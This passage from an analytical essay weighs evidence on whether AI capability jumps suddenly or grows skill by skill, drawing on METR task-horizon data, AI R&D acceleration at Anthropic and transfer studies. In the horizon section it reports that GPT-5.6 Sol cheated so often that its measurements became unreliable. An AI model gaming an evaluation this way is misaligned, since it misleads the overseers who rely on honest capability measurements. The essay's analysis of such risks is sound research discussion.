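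A finite horizon could be long enough to be dangerous. An agent with a constant hazard rate would have an 80% chance of completing a 2,000-hour plan if it made a fatal mistake about once every 9,000 hours on average.

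## Does smooth growth in task horizons count against a threshold?

No agent has been shown to carry out a 2,000-hour plan, but agents have been completing increasingly long tasks for years. Their task horizons should lengthen fairly steadily from model to model if they improve one skill at a time, but if a general planner forms in one model, its horizon could be far longer than its predecessor's. METR has estimated horizons for models going back to 2019, so we can look for such a jump.

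### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it used for most of 2026, has 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with clear instructions and a program that scores the result. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a task has to be a single piece of work that people couldn't easily divide among themselves. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems therefore counts as doing a one-hour task 1,000 times.

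METR then pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The professionals get the same instructions as the agents and have no experience with the project, so a regular employee would probably be faster. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

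Next, METR puts the model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. Reviewers look for cheating, which normally counts as failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. α is higher for more capable agents, and β is how quickly the log-odds of success fall as tasks get longer. METR calculates the horizons from this curve.

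For example, METR estimates Claude Opus 4.6's task horizon at just under 12 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%. On that curve, the odds of success fall by about a third each time task length doubles, so Opus 4.6 would have about a 40% chance on a 24-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at every task of that length. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

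### The trend since 2019

In its first horizon paper, in March 2025, METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR re-estimated the doubling time with Time Horizon 1.1, it was similar for the whole period, at 196 days, but shorter for recent models, at 131 days for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Some of that speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line steeper even though the models hadn't changed. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler examined another source of error, the human timings. Allowing for uncertainty in them moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.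 ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 20 update, has the newest measurements and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in 2023, and it takes about nine doublings to get from there to 40 hours.

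### Where the measurements fail

Measurements are worst at the end of the trend, where a recent jump would appear. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Only 31 of those tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31.

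The top of the interval for Mythos is about 6.5 times the bottom. At a doubling time of 131 days, that range covers almost a year of progress. So Mythos could have been many months ahead of or behind the trend without METR being able to tell.

GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated so often. METR got three very different estimates, depending on how it treated the cheating attempts.

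| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than a year and a half of progress at the same rate. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models, partly from OpenAI's other benchmark results and partly from the long-term trend. That judgment is reasonable, but an unclear result that is interpreted using the trend can't also be evidence that the trend has continued.

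### Looking for a break

According to the threshold view, the task horizon should jump or start growing much faster when a planner forms. The relationship between success and task length, and performance in many kinds of work, might change at the same time. The piecemeal view predicts fairly steady growth, with different kinds of work improving at different times.

The period up to 2025 was a fair test of whether the horizon would jump. Developers greatly increased reinforcement learning, which trains models on results and is one of the more plausible ways to produce a planner. They also completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. But GPT-5's horizon was only a little over two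 hours, and he saw no very large jumps. He estimated that the doubling time had shortened from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

This change in slope could count as partial support for the threshold view. But a better training method or more spending can also speed up progress, and the change seems to have taken more than a year.

The relationship between success and task length is harder to interpret. A planner could handle cases that an agent's heuristics miss and prevent its odd failures on short tasks, which would bring the 80% horizon closer to the 50% horizon. Or it could make length matter less, which would flatten the curve and move the two horizons further apart. Either way, the ratio between them should change suddenly. METR's estimates, including the GPT-5 figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), show the ratio declining gradually.

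| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 hours 34 minutes | 55 minutes | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 |

Even this decline may not be real. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's standard method, which gives each model its own β, with a version in which all the models share one β and therefore the same ratio. The shared version predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better by 11 of 12 measures. So the data give little reason to think that any model's success depends on task length in a new way.

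Different kinds of work haven't jumped together either. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but with very different horizons. The November update added tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. We'd expect this pattern if models acquire skills mainly where training can reward them. A general planner could still have poor judgment about research, but anyone who thinks one core makes AI better at everything has to explain why these tasks lag behind.

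Individual tasks show signs of sudden change. When a model attempts the same task several times, it usually succeeds every time or fails every time. Nguyen and Fithian found this in 83% of such sets of attempts, whereas METR's curve would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. So as models improve, they must go from nearly always failing at many tasks to nearly always succeeding at them. The overall trend is smooth because this happens to different tasks at different times. If separate skills were combining into a planner, we'd expect one new model to start succeeding at a large share of the remaining tasks at once.

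### How much evidence is a smooth trend?

Task horizons doubled about 10 times in six years, at seven months per doubling, and about five more times as they grew from an hour in early 2025 to a working week. During those 15 doublings, developers made models much larger, turned them into chatbots, gave them tools and trained them to reason at length. Any of these changes could have pushed models past a threshold, but none produced a jump large enough to stand out from the trend.

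We can roughly estimate the strength of this argument by assuming that every doubling has the same chance of bringing a jump and that we know nothing about this chance beforehand. After 15 doublings without a jump, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of one in the next doubling at 1 in 17, or about 6%. The chance of at least one jump in the next 12 doublings, which would take the horizon to about 80 years of work, is 12 in 28, or 43%. So even if we accept the argument fully, smooth growth so far makes a jump unlikely in the next doubling but doesn't rule one out later.

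A defender of the threshold view would reply that doublings are not all alike. Perhaps an agent with a four-minute horizon had no chance of becoming a general planner, and the threshold is still ahead. How much this reply helps depends on where the defender places the threshold. Anyone who thought an agent would need a general planner to do a day's programming should now be much less confident. Someone who thought an agent would need one only to run a research program for years should be only slightly less confident, but has also made no prediction that today's horizons could test.

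Another reply is that METR's tasks are too clean. They are self-contained, they have clear goals, and a program can score them. Real work involves other people, unwritten knowledge and goals that change. METR acknowledges that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program scores it. A bundle of heuristics might therefore keep doing better on METR's tasks without becoming much more of an agent.

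Some data from inside AI companies support this concern. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with OpenAI's and Google's own figures for the length of research tasks their models can complete at work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted.

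This gap could support the threshold view. If a single missing ability explained the whole gap, supplying that ability could make OpenAI's real-world horizon 33 times as long, which is about five doublings. But the gap probably has many causes, such as missing context, vague instructions and poor judgment, and developers can reduce these one at a time. The long horizons in Naam's comparison are also extrapolations, so part of the gap could come from overestimating them.

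### Could the scale hide a jump?

Whether growth looks smooth also depends on the scale. METR's chart is logarithmic, so going from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as going from 30 hours to 300. On a linear scale, nearly all the growth since 2019 would appear to have happened in the past year. Gregory Lewis makes the general objection in the title of an August 2026 essay, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*.

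Nguyen and Fithian found a specific case of this problem. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then compared this with how long the task takes people. Over most of the range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. But tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are all almost equally hard for AI. A slight improvement can therefore move a model's horizon across most of this range, so the horizon grows much more than the model's ability. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

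Where difficulty instead rises steeply with task length, a model could become far more able while its horizon hardly moves. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nobody knows whether difficulty will be flat or steep for tasks longer than those in the current set. The next apparent jump in horizon could therefore be an artifact, and a real jump in ability could look like ordinary progress.

But the smooth trend doesn't seem to be an artifact of measuring ability in human time. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly from which tasks it solved, on a scale where each additional unit raises the log-odds of success on every task by the same amount. After they rescaled these estimates to match METR's chart, the two trends were almost identical, so ability grew about as steadily as horizons did.

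This method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, and Nguyen and Fithian didn't test that assumption. If a planner formed, it would probably help most on unusual tasks, where heuristics fail, so some tasks that had been hard would become relatively easy. A change in how tasks rank by difficulty could be a better sign of a threshold than a jump in the horizon.

### What if each doubling is easier than the last?

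Growth could also become explosive without a threshold. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, allows for this in its forecasting model with a parameter, d. Each doubling of the horizon requires d times as much progress as the one before, where progress means growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). With steady progress, the horizon grows exponentially if d is 1. Its growth rate falls over time if d is above 1 and rises if d is below 1. If d is below 1, the horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of progress, equal to 1 ÷ (1 − d) times what the first doubling required.

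A simplified calculation shows how much depends on this number. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours, the next doubling takes four months, and effective compute grows steadily.

| d | Time to a horizon of about 80 working years | Time to an unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.1 years | Never |
| 1 | 4 years | Never |
| 0.9 | 2.4 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.8 | 1.6 years | 1.7 years |

The full model also lets AI speed up AI research, which shortens these times. Past data can't determine d precisely. The doubling time has fallen, which suggests d is below 1, but new training methods could also have caused the fall. One early forecast of accelerating growth clearly predicted too fast a rise. In August 2025, a commenter under tdo's post noted that a curve from *AI 2027* put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5.2, released that December, reached 55 minutes.

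A value of d below 1 would also make a threshold harder to recognize. If d is 0.8, the horizon goes from about seven working years to infinity in the last three months, so two models released three months apart could differ by that much without any sudden internal change. The curve before the jump would help to distinguish this case from a threshold, because growth would already have been speeding up for a long time.

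### Mythos and hacking

The first candidate for a real break is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organizations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* The review found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear on how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice.

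Mythos improved more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Better planning might explain this, since exploiting a flaw can take a long chain of steps, but so could more training on exploitation. A seven-month jump is also small compared with the ten-year jump that Christiano estimated for Go.

Mythos also didn't clearly jump on METR's broader set of tasks. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February. With a doubling time of 131 days, we'd expect about 16.5 hours two months later, and METR's estimate for Mythos was at least 16 hours. The interval around that estimate is wide enough to allow for a jump, but the existing trend can explain the result without one.

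### Anthropic's doubled pace

A broader candidate appeared in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data.

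METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into one scale, so a jump across many kinds of work should be visible on it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

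When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

This is a break in slope, but there may also have been a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data quite well. According to dprkay, METR gives reasons to reject a jump without faster growth afterward. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, so a jump could reflect the increase in size. If so, progress should slow again unless Anthropic keeps making its models larger at the same pace.

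Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. On a simple reading, if Anthropic's rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2, AI's help accounts for 0.8 of the increase and everything else for 0.2. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

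### Is faster research enough to explain it?

To double the overall pace, AI has to make researchers much more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI improves through both more computing power and better methods. If each had been responsible for half of the progress, and computing power kept growing at the old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace.

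Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of discovery without more computing power takes nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that AI initially had to multiply researchers' labor by about four to nine to triple the pace. The easiest discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up, so she guesses that the multiple is now around ten. Anthropic's employees informally reported about twelve.

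A tenfold increase in a researcher's output could come from steady progress rather than a threshold. If AI takes over a share s of a researcher's work and does it in almost no time, the researcher works 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast. That is 5 times as fast when AI does 80% of the work, 10 times at 90% and 20 times at 95%. Raising the share from 80% to 90% therefore doubles the researcher's output. AI could take on the larger share by getting better at writing code and running experiments, without any change in the kind of agent it is.

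The November tests fit this explanation. Models can speed up research a great deal while people choose what to study, and the models tested still couldn't design an evaluation that METR's staff found useful. If the acceleration came from a general planner with good research judgment, we'd expect the models to do better at designing one.

Some evidence does support a threshold. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that a moderate increase in capability scores brought a large increase in research labor. We would expect this if separate skills had begun to work together, although the arithmetic above predicts it too. Davidson also thinks that some of the faster progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, especially through reinforcement learning. This second point bears more directly on the threshold view, which requires capability to jump relative to developers' effort.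 But if most of the acceleration came from extra labor, progress per unit of effort rose only a little.

Outsiders can't examine this much further. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted evidence might show whether researchers' productivity rose gradually or jumped with one particular model.

Anthropic's safety policy sets its own threshold at the point where AI has made progress about twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it might very soon meet its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it already had. In an amended filing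 on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic chose these thresholds in advance as points on a rising curve, so crossing them isn't evidence that its models became a different kind of agent.

Because AI is now speeding up AI research, progress could still become very sudden in calendar time. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of this feedback loop leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. Davidson is less sure that the loop will keep speeding up, because computing power for experiments could become a bottleneck.

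If the loop speeds up, horizons plotted against release dates will bend sharply upward whether or not a planner has formed. To tell a faster loop from a new planner, researchers would have to plot horizons against the computing power and research labor behind each model. A jump on that chart would be much stronger evidence for a threshold than a jump on METR's.

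## Could agency and generality build up skill by skill?

No clear jump has appeared so far. In a debate with Yudkowsky that began in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson offered an explanation of how AI could become general without one. He thinks a general intelligence would consist of many separate tools and a great deal of knowledge, with no core that makes the rest work.

### Thousands of modules

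Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Brains do these tasks by combining useful modules, and computers by combining pieces of software. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so there is no single place to improve it. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he expects intelligence to progress through "lots of little things", as living organisms and industry do. He also thinks the research on human origins attributes language and culture to several modest changes in the brain.

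He compares the idea of one sudden breakthrough to a mistake someone might have made in the year 1000. Industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people to use them. But someone who knew that industry was coming, and that it would be powerful and involve iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging it alone and using it to make the whole town submit.

Hanson also drew on nine years as an AI researcher, mostly in the 1980s. In his experience, the choice between reasonable architectures never made a huge difference, and getting many details right mattered more. That experience is now a less reliable guide in one respect. He wrote in 2014 that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, but a single type of network has since learned to translate, write programs and prove theorems.

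Matthew Barnett makes the best case against Hanson in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023). Developers now train one foundation model on a broad range of data and adapt it cheaply to each job, instead of training a new model from scratch each time. Suppose automating each kind of work used to cost $1 trillion, but now it costs $999 billion to build a foundation model and $1 billion to adapt it to each job. The first job still costs $1 trillion, but 100 jobs cost about $1.1 trillion instead of $100 trillion. Companies would quickly go from automating almost nothing to automating almost anything.

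This is a good reason to expect one large shared investment, but a large investment can still produce gradual gains. Barnett notes that each version of GPT was more general than the last. He guessed that it would take five to ten tenfold increases in training compute to get from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate almost everything. If each model used ten times as much compute as its predecessor, there would be several models in between, each more useful than the one before.

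Foundation models also fit part of Hanson's view. He thought intelligence consisted mostly of content, and these models learn an enormous amount of it from human writing. He was wrong about how quickly a machine could acquire that content, but his error doesn't show that a machine needs a core to acquire it.

In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson says it would change his mind if citations were more concentrated in a few papers in AI than in other fields, which would suggest that large breakthroughs drive more of AI's progress. But this would be evidence about how ideas arrive, and even a small idea could supply the last part a planner needs.

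### Services in place of one agent

In another version of the piecemeal view, AI could become general as a growing collection of services, each with a limited job, rather than as a single system. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed this model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and called it comprehensive AI services.

He starts from the fact that AI research consists of tasks. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can gradually automate these too, and better AI will then speed up the development of new services. No system has to redesign itself. The collection of services becomes general because one of them develops new ones.

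Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and each service as a tile that covers part of it. If a new task falls into a gap between tiles, a slower and more expensive service trains a system to fill the gap. Automated research and development handles tasks too unfamiliar for that service. Together, the services can learn to do any task, although none has to be a general planner.

His best example of a limited service is translation, which shows that broad knowledge doesn't have to come with broad goals. A superb translator would need deep knowledge of psychology, history and engineering, but would use it only to turn one text into another.

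Critics doubted that separate services could compete with a single agent. Hanson collects several objections in *How Lumpy AI Services?* Rohin Shah expected services to come first, but thought a single agent would then outperform them at most tasks, because networks trained on a whole job tend to beat systems that people assemble from parts. Another critic argued that merging services is more efficient if many of them need the same abilities. Soares told Drexler that services either wouldn't contain the heart of intelligence, and so wouldn't matter, or would put enough of it into one service to recreate the whole alignment problem there.

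Hanson replies with an analogy to companies, which tend to do a job themselves only when it needs close coordination with their other work, and otherwise buy it from someone else. Marx had expected capitalism to produce a few giant monopolies instead. The analogy suggests that a single agent's advantage depends on how much coordination a job needs. A translator can work alone for hours, but in a database migration a rejected password may change the plan, the schedule and the backups, so it helps to have one agent keep track of everything.

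The critics were largely right about the underlying models. Drexler has acknowledged that he expected specialized systems, whereas one language model can provide many services. He also grants that this significantly weakens his argument that a single general agent would be harder to build. But developers still give general models limited roles. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes current AI as "a pool of resources, not a creature", with many copies and kinds of models working together.

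This supports Drexler's claim that AI can be general without being a unified agent. It doesn't support the stronger claim that limiting an AI's role prevents agency, because a general model that translates a contract may also be able to plan a cyberattack. Drexler himself sees no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents, and warns that connected services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

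### Taking an agent apart

A later argument is that agency can be divided into parts and supplied by separate systems, none of which would be much of an agent alone. An agent needs a goal, an understanding of its situation, a way to make plans, and a way to carry them out. For a database migration, the company could write down the goal, monitoring software could report the state of both servers, a language model could propose a plan, and ordinary scripts could run it.

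People already divide agency so that one party pursues a goal that comes from somewhere else. A company's board plans toward a goal that the law assigns to the company. A doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies nearly everything except the patient's wishes. Language-model agents usually get their goals from a written prompt.

It seems possible for a system to plan without wanting the result. A homeowner can work out how a burglar would get in without wanting to steal anything. But training might not produce a strong planner without also giving it aims of its own, which could distort the plans it makes for others.

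The parts also depend on one another. Good planning includes deciding what to find out, so it affects the agent's understanding of its situation. Passing all the relevant details between systems takes time, and some may get lost. These delays and losses are minor for a plan that someone can write once and follow, but serious when the plan changes every few minutes.

Even if agency can be divided into parts, it may not develop gradually. An engineer could connect four finished parts in an afternoon, and the combined system might do things that none of the parts could do alone. The case for gradual growth therefore depends on Ngo's point that people can fill in for missing abilities, so developers can use each part before they have the rest.

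### Why tools turn into agents

If developers can keep the parts separate, they could also have the AI supply only information or advice and leave the final decisions to people. Such a system is often called a tool AI. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement is unstable, for two reasons.

One is economic. If a person accounts for half the time a process takes, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the process. People also make mistakes. In chess contests where people chose between moves suggested by programs, human errors increasingly decided games by about 2007, and these were sometimes as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also often want the result more than the advice, as when they use a navigation app to reach a destination.

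The other reason is that acting makes a system better at learning and thinking. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem, and when to consult a database or run an experiment. Gwern points out that an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions, so it should never have to do worse than a tool. This assumes it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

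The usual reply is that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a fixed body of text, without taking any actions. Gwern agrees that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. Current training uses both text prediction and reinforcement learning, and developers now sell agents widely, so he seems to be right that AI is moving toward agents.

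Neither argument requires agency to arrive suddenly, since a company can let an agent take a few more actions without approval each month. But the economic argument suggests one way that effective capability could jump. Suppose an AI takes nine hours to do a job and a person takes one hour to review it. Skipping the review saves only 10% of the time. If the AI later needs only one minute, skipping the review cuts the total from 61 minutes to one. The company's decision to skip the review would cause the jump, even if the AI had improved gradually and worked in the same way throughout.

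### More practice, longer horizons

Economic pressure can explain why developers want agents, but not why agents' task horizons have grown exponentially. One theory attributes the growth to the supply of training tasks. It treats each job as a set of subtasks drawn from a large pool, and assumes that an agent has learned only some of the subtasks in that pool. Longer jobs contain more subtasks, so they are more likely to include one the agent can't do.

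The arithmetic is the same as in Ord's half-life model, but the hazard rate, h, is now the share of subtasks that the agent can't do. That would help explain Nguyen and Fithian's finding that models usually either always succeed or always fail at a given task.

The theory then assumes that h falls as a power of D, the amount of relevant training data:

h = c ÷ Dᵃ

Here c and a are positive constants. When h is small, the horizon is proportional to 1/h, and therefore to Dᵃ. If developers increase D exponentially, the horizon also grows exponentially. This growth doesn't require a core or a sudden improvement in any one skill.

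Nobody has established why h should follow this formula. h may follow it because some subtasks are thousands of times more common than others. Training would cover the common ones quickly, and developers would then need far more data to cover the rare ones.

The formula implies that if the supply of practice grows more slowly, horizons will too. If the supply grows tenfold each year and the horizon doubles every four months, *a* is about 0.9.

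| Yearly growth in relevant training data | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 4 months |
| 4 times | 6.6 months |
| 1.5 times | 23 months |

In software and mathematics, developers can turn computing power into practice by generating tasks that a program can score. But they can't increase spending on computing power tenfold every year for long, and hardware alone improves much more slowly. If horizons grew more slowly once this spending slowed, that would support the theory, though a planner that needed computing power to improve would slow down too.

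The theory doesn't account for models completing longer tasks when they have more time to reason, even without new training data. It also treats coordinating a project as just another subtask. If every long project requires coordination, an agent that lacks this skill will fail at all of them, however many other subtasks it has learned. Learning to coordinate could then produce a jump in the agent's abilities.

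People also learn to manage projects lasting years from far fewer examples than language models use. An AI that learned as efficiently as people do could lengthen its horizon without much more data, much like an AI with a core of general intelligence. The theory describes how horizons can grow when learning efficiency changes slowly, but it doesn't show that efficiency will always do so.

### Does practice in one subject help in others?

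The piecemeal view depends on some transfer between skills, because developers can't supply practice for every situation an agent will meet. But if practice in one subject improved everything about equally, that practice would be hard to distinguish from training a general core. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 falls between no transfer and equal improvement in everything.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but in many other subjects one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but didn't help in every subject.

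To find out why, Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies Qwen used before and after the mathematics training. They had each version answer 240 questions 16 times. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that training concentrated the model on strategies that had earned rewards. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts. The original model may still have been capable of some of these strategies, since a strategy it used 5% of the time would have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

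In their mathematical model, the same training can help with one task and hurt another. Suppose an AI model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and always carries out its chosen strategy correctly. If similar training problems reward A and B equally but never reward C, training eventually eliminates C and keeps the original ratio between A and B. The AI model then uses B 37.5% of the time, so its success rate on a new task that only B can solve rises from 30% to 37.5%. On a task that only C can solve, its success rate falls from 20% to zero.

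*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) supports the idea that strategies determine what transfers. It finds that changing a model's reasoning strategies greatly improves its performance on unfamiliar problems, in controlled tests about functions that transform strings of characters.

Transfer also depends on which skill is trained. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates lower bounds on a trained model's accuracy in other subjects. Training on mathematics raised the bound in every other subject tested, by as much as 25.9 percentage points for general reasoning. Training on SQL, a language for querying databases, lowered the bound for mathematics by 4 points. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning on mathematics brings only limited gains in other skills, though it preserves them better than training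 the model to imitate worked answers.

Training on open-ended tasks seems to transfer better to tasks that a program can score than the other way around. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares the two kinds of training, using the same algorithm and number of prompts for each. Training on open-ended conversation, scored by a model of human preferences, also brought large gains in reasoning and coding. Training on program-scored tasks improved reasoning, but its gains in conversation leveled off much lower.

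The most striking case of transfer is in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026). Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model only on logic puzzles, then tested it on hard mathematics. Learning from worked puzzle solutions gave the model basic reasoning steps and raised the share of math problems it could solve within 32 attempts by 7 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning added 6 more points by combining these steps into longer chains of calculating and checking. Their full method raised the share from 16% to 36%.

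This is a small example of existing skills combining into something more useful, which fits the threshold view. But the combined skill was a way of reasoning through puzzles and mathematics, and the model still failed at nearly two-thirds of the problems. The best current agents are much larger than the models in these studies and are trained on far more varied tasks, so their skills could transfer more broadly. Still, the studies give no reason to assume that transfer extends to every task.

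### Does one common factor mean one core?

Another test of generality is whether models that do well at one thing do well at everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that explain the most variation between models' scores. It finds one large component, which Epoch AI interprets as general capability. A second component is barely larger than random data would produce, and the rest look like noise.

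The second component roughly separates models that are good at agentic tasks from those that are good at vision and mathematics. If this component is real, agentic skill can vary somewhat independently of general capability.

Epoch AI also finds a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. Squaring these figures suggests that a model's rank on one benchmark typically accounts for roughly 46% of the variation in ranks on a benchmark from another category, compared with 62% within a category. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations, because newer models are better at almost everything.

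Other analyses differ on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* describes one that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) and another that found only one. It argues that such results depend on having a diverse enough set of tests. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* finds that a single scale works less well when people are included in the comparison, because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI.

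Even a strong common factor wouldn't show that models have a core. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general intelligence in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, and Hanson notes that these correlations can arise without any central ability. If most tasks use many modules, any two will share some of them.

For example, suppose there are 100 equally important modules whose quality varies independently from model to model, and each task uses a random 68 of them. Two tasks share about 46 modules on average, so their scores have a correlation of about 46/68, or 0.68. This matches Epoch AI's figure for different categories, although no module in the example is general. Real modules probably also improve together, because a developer with more computing power and better data can improve many at once.

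### Work that is hard to check

Averages across benchmarks can also hide large weaknesses, especially in work that can't be scored automatically. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

With only 92 pairs, the 60% score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the model may have been only slightly better than chance. Sarah Wang reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) that two newer models scored near chance and one below it. The below-chance score could be bad luck, but nothing in these results suggests that the recent gains in hacking and programming brought better judgment about research.

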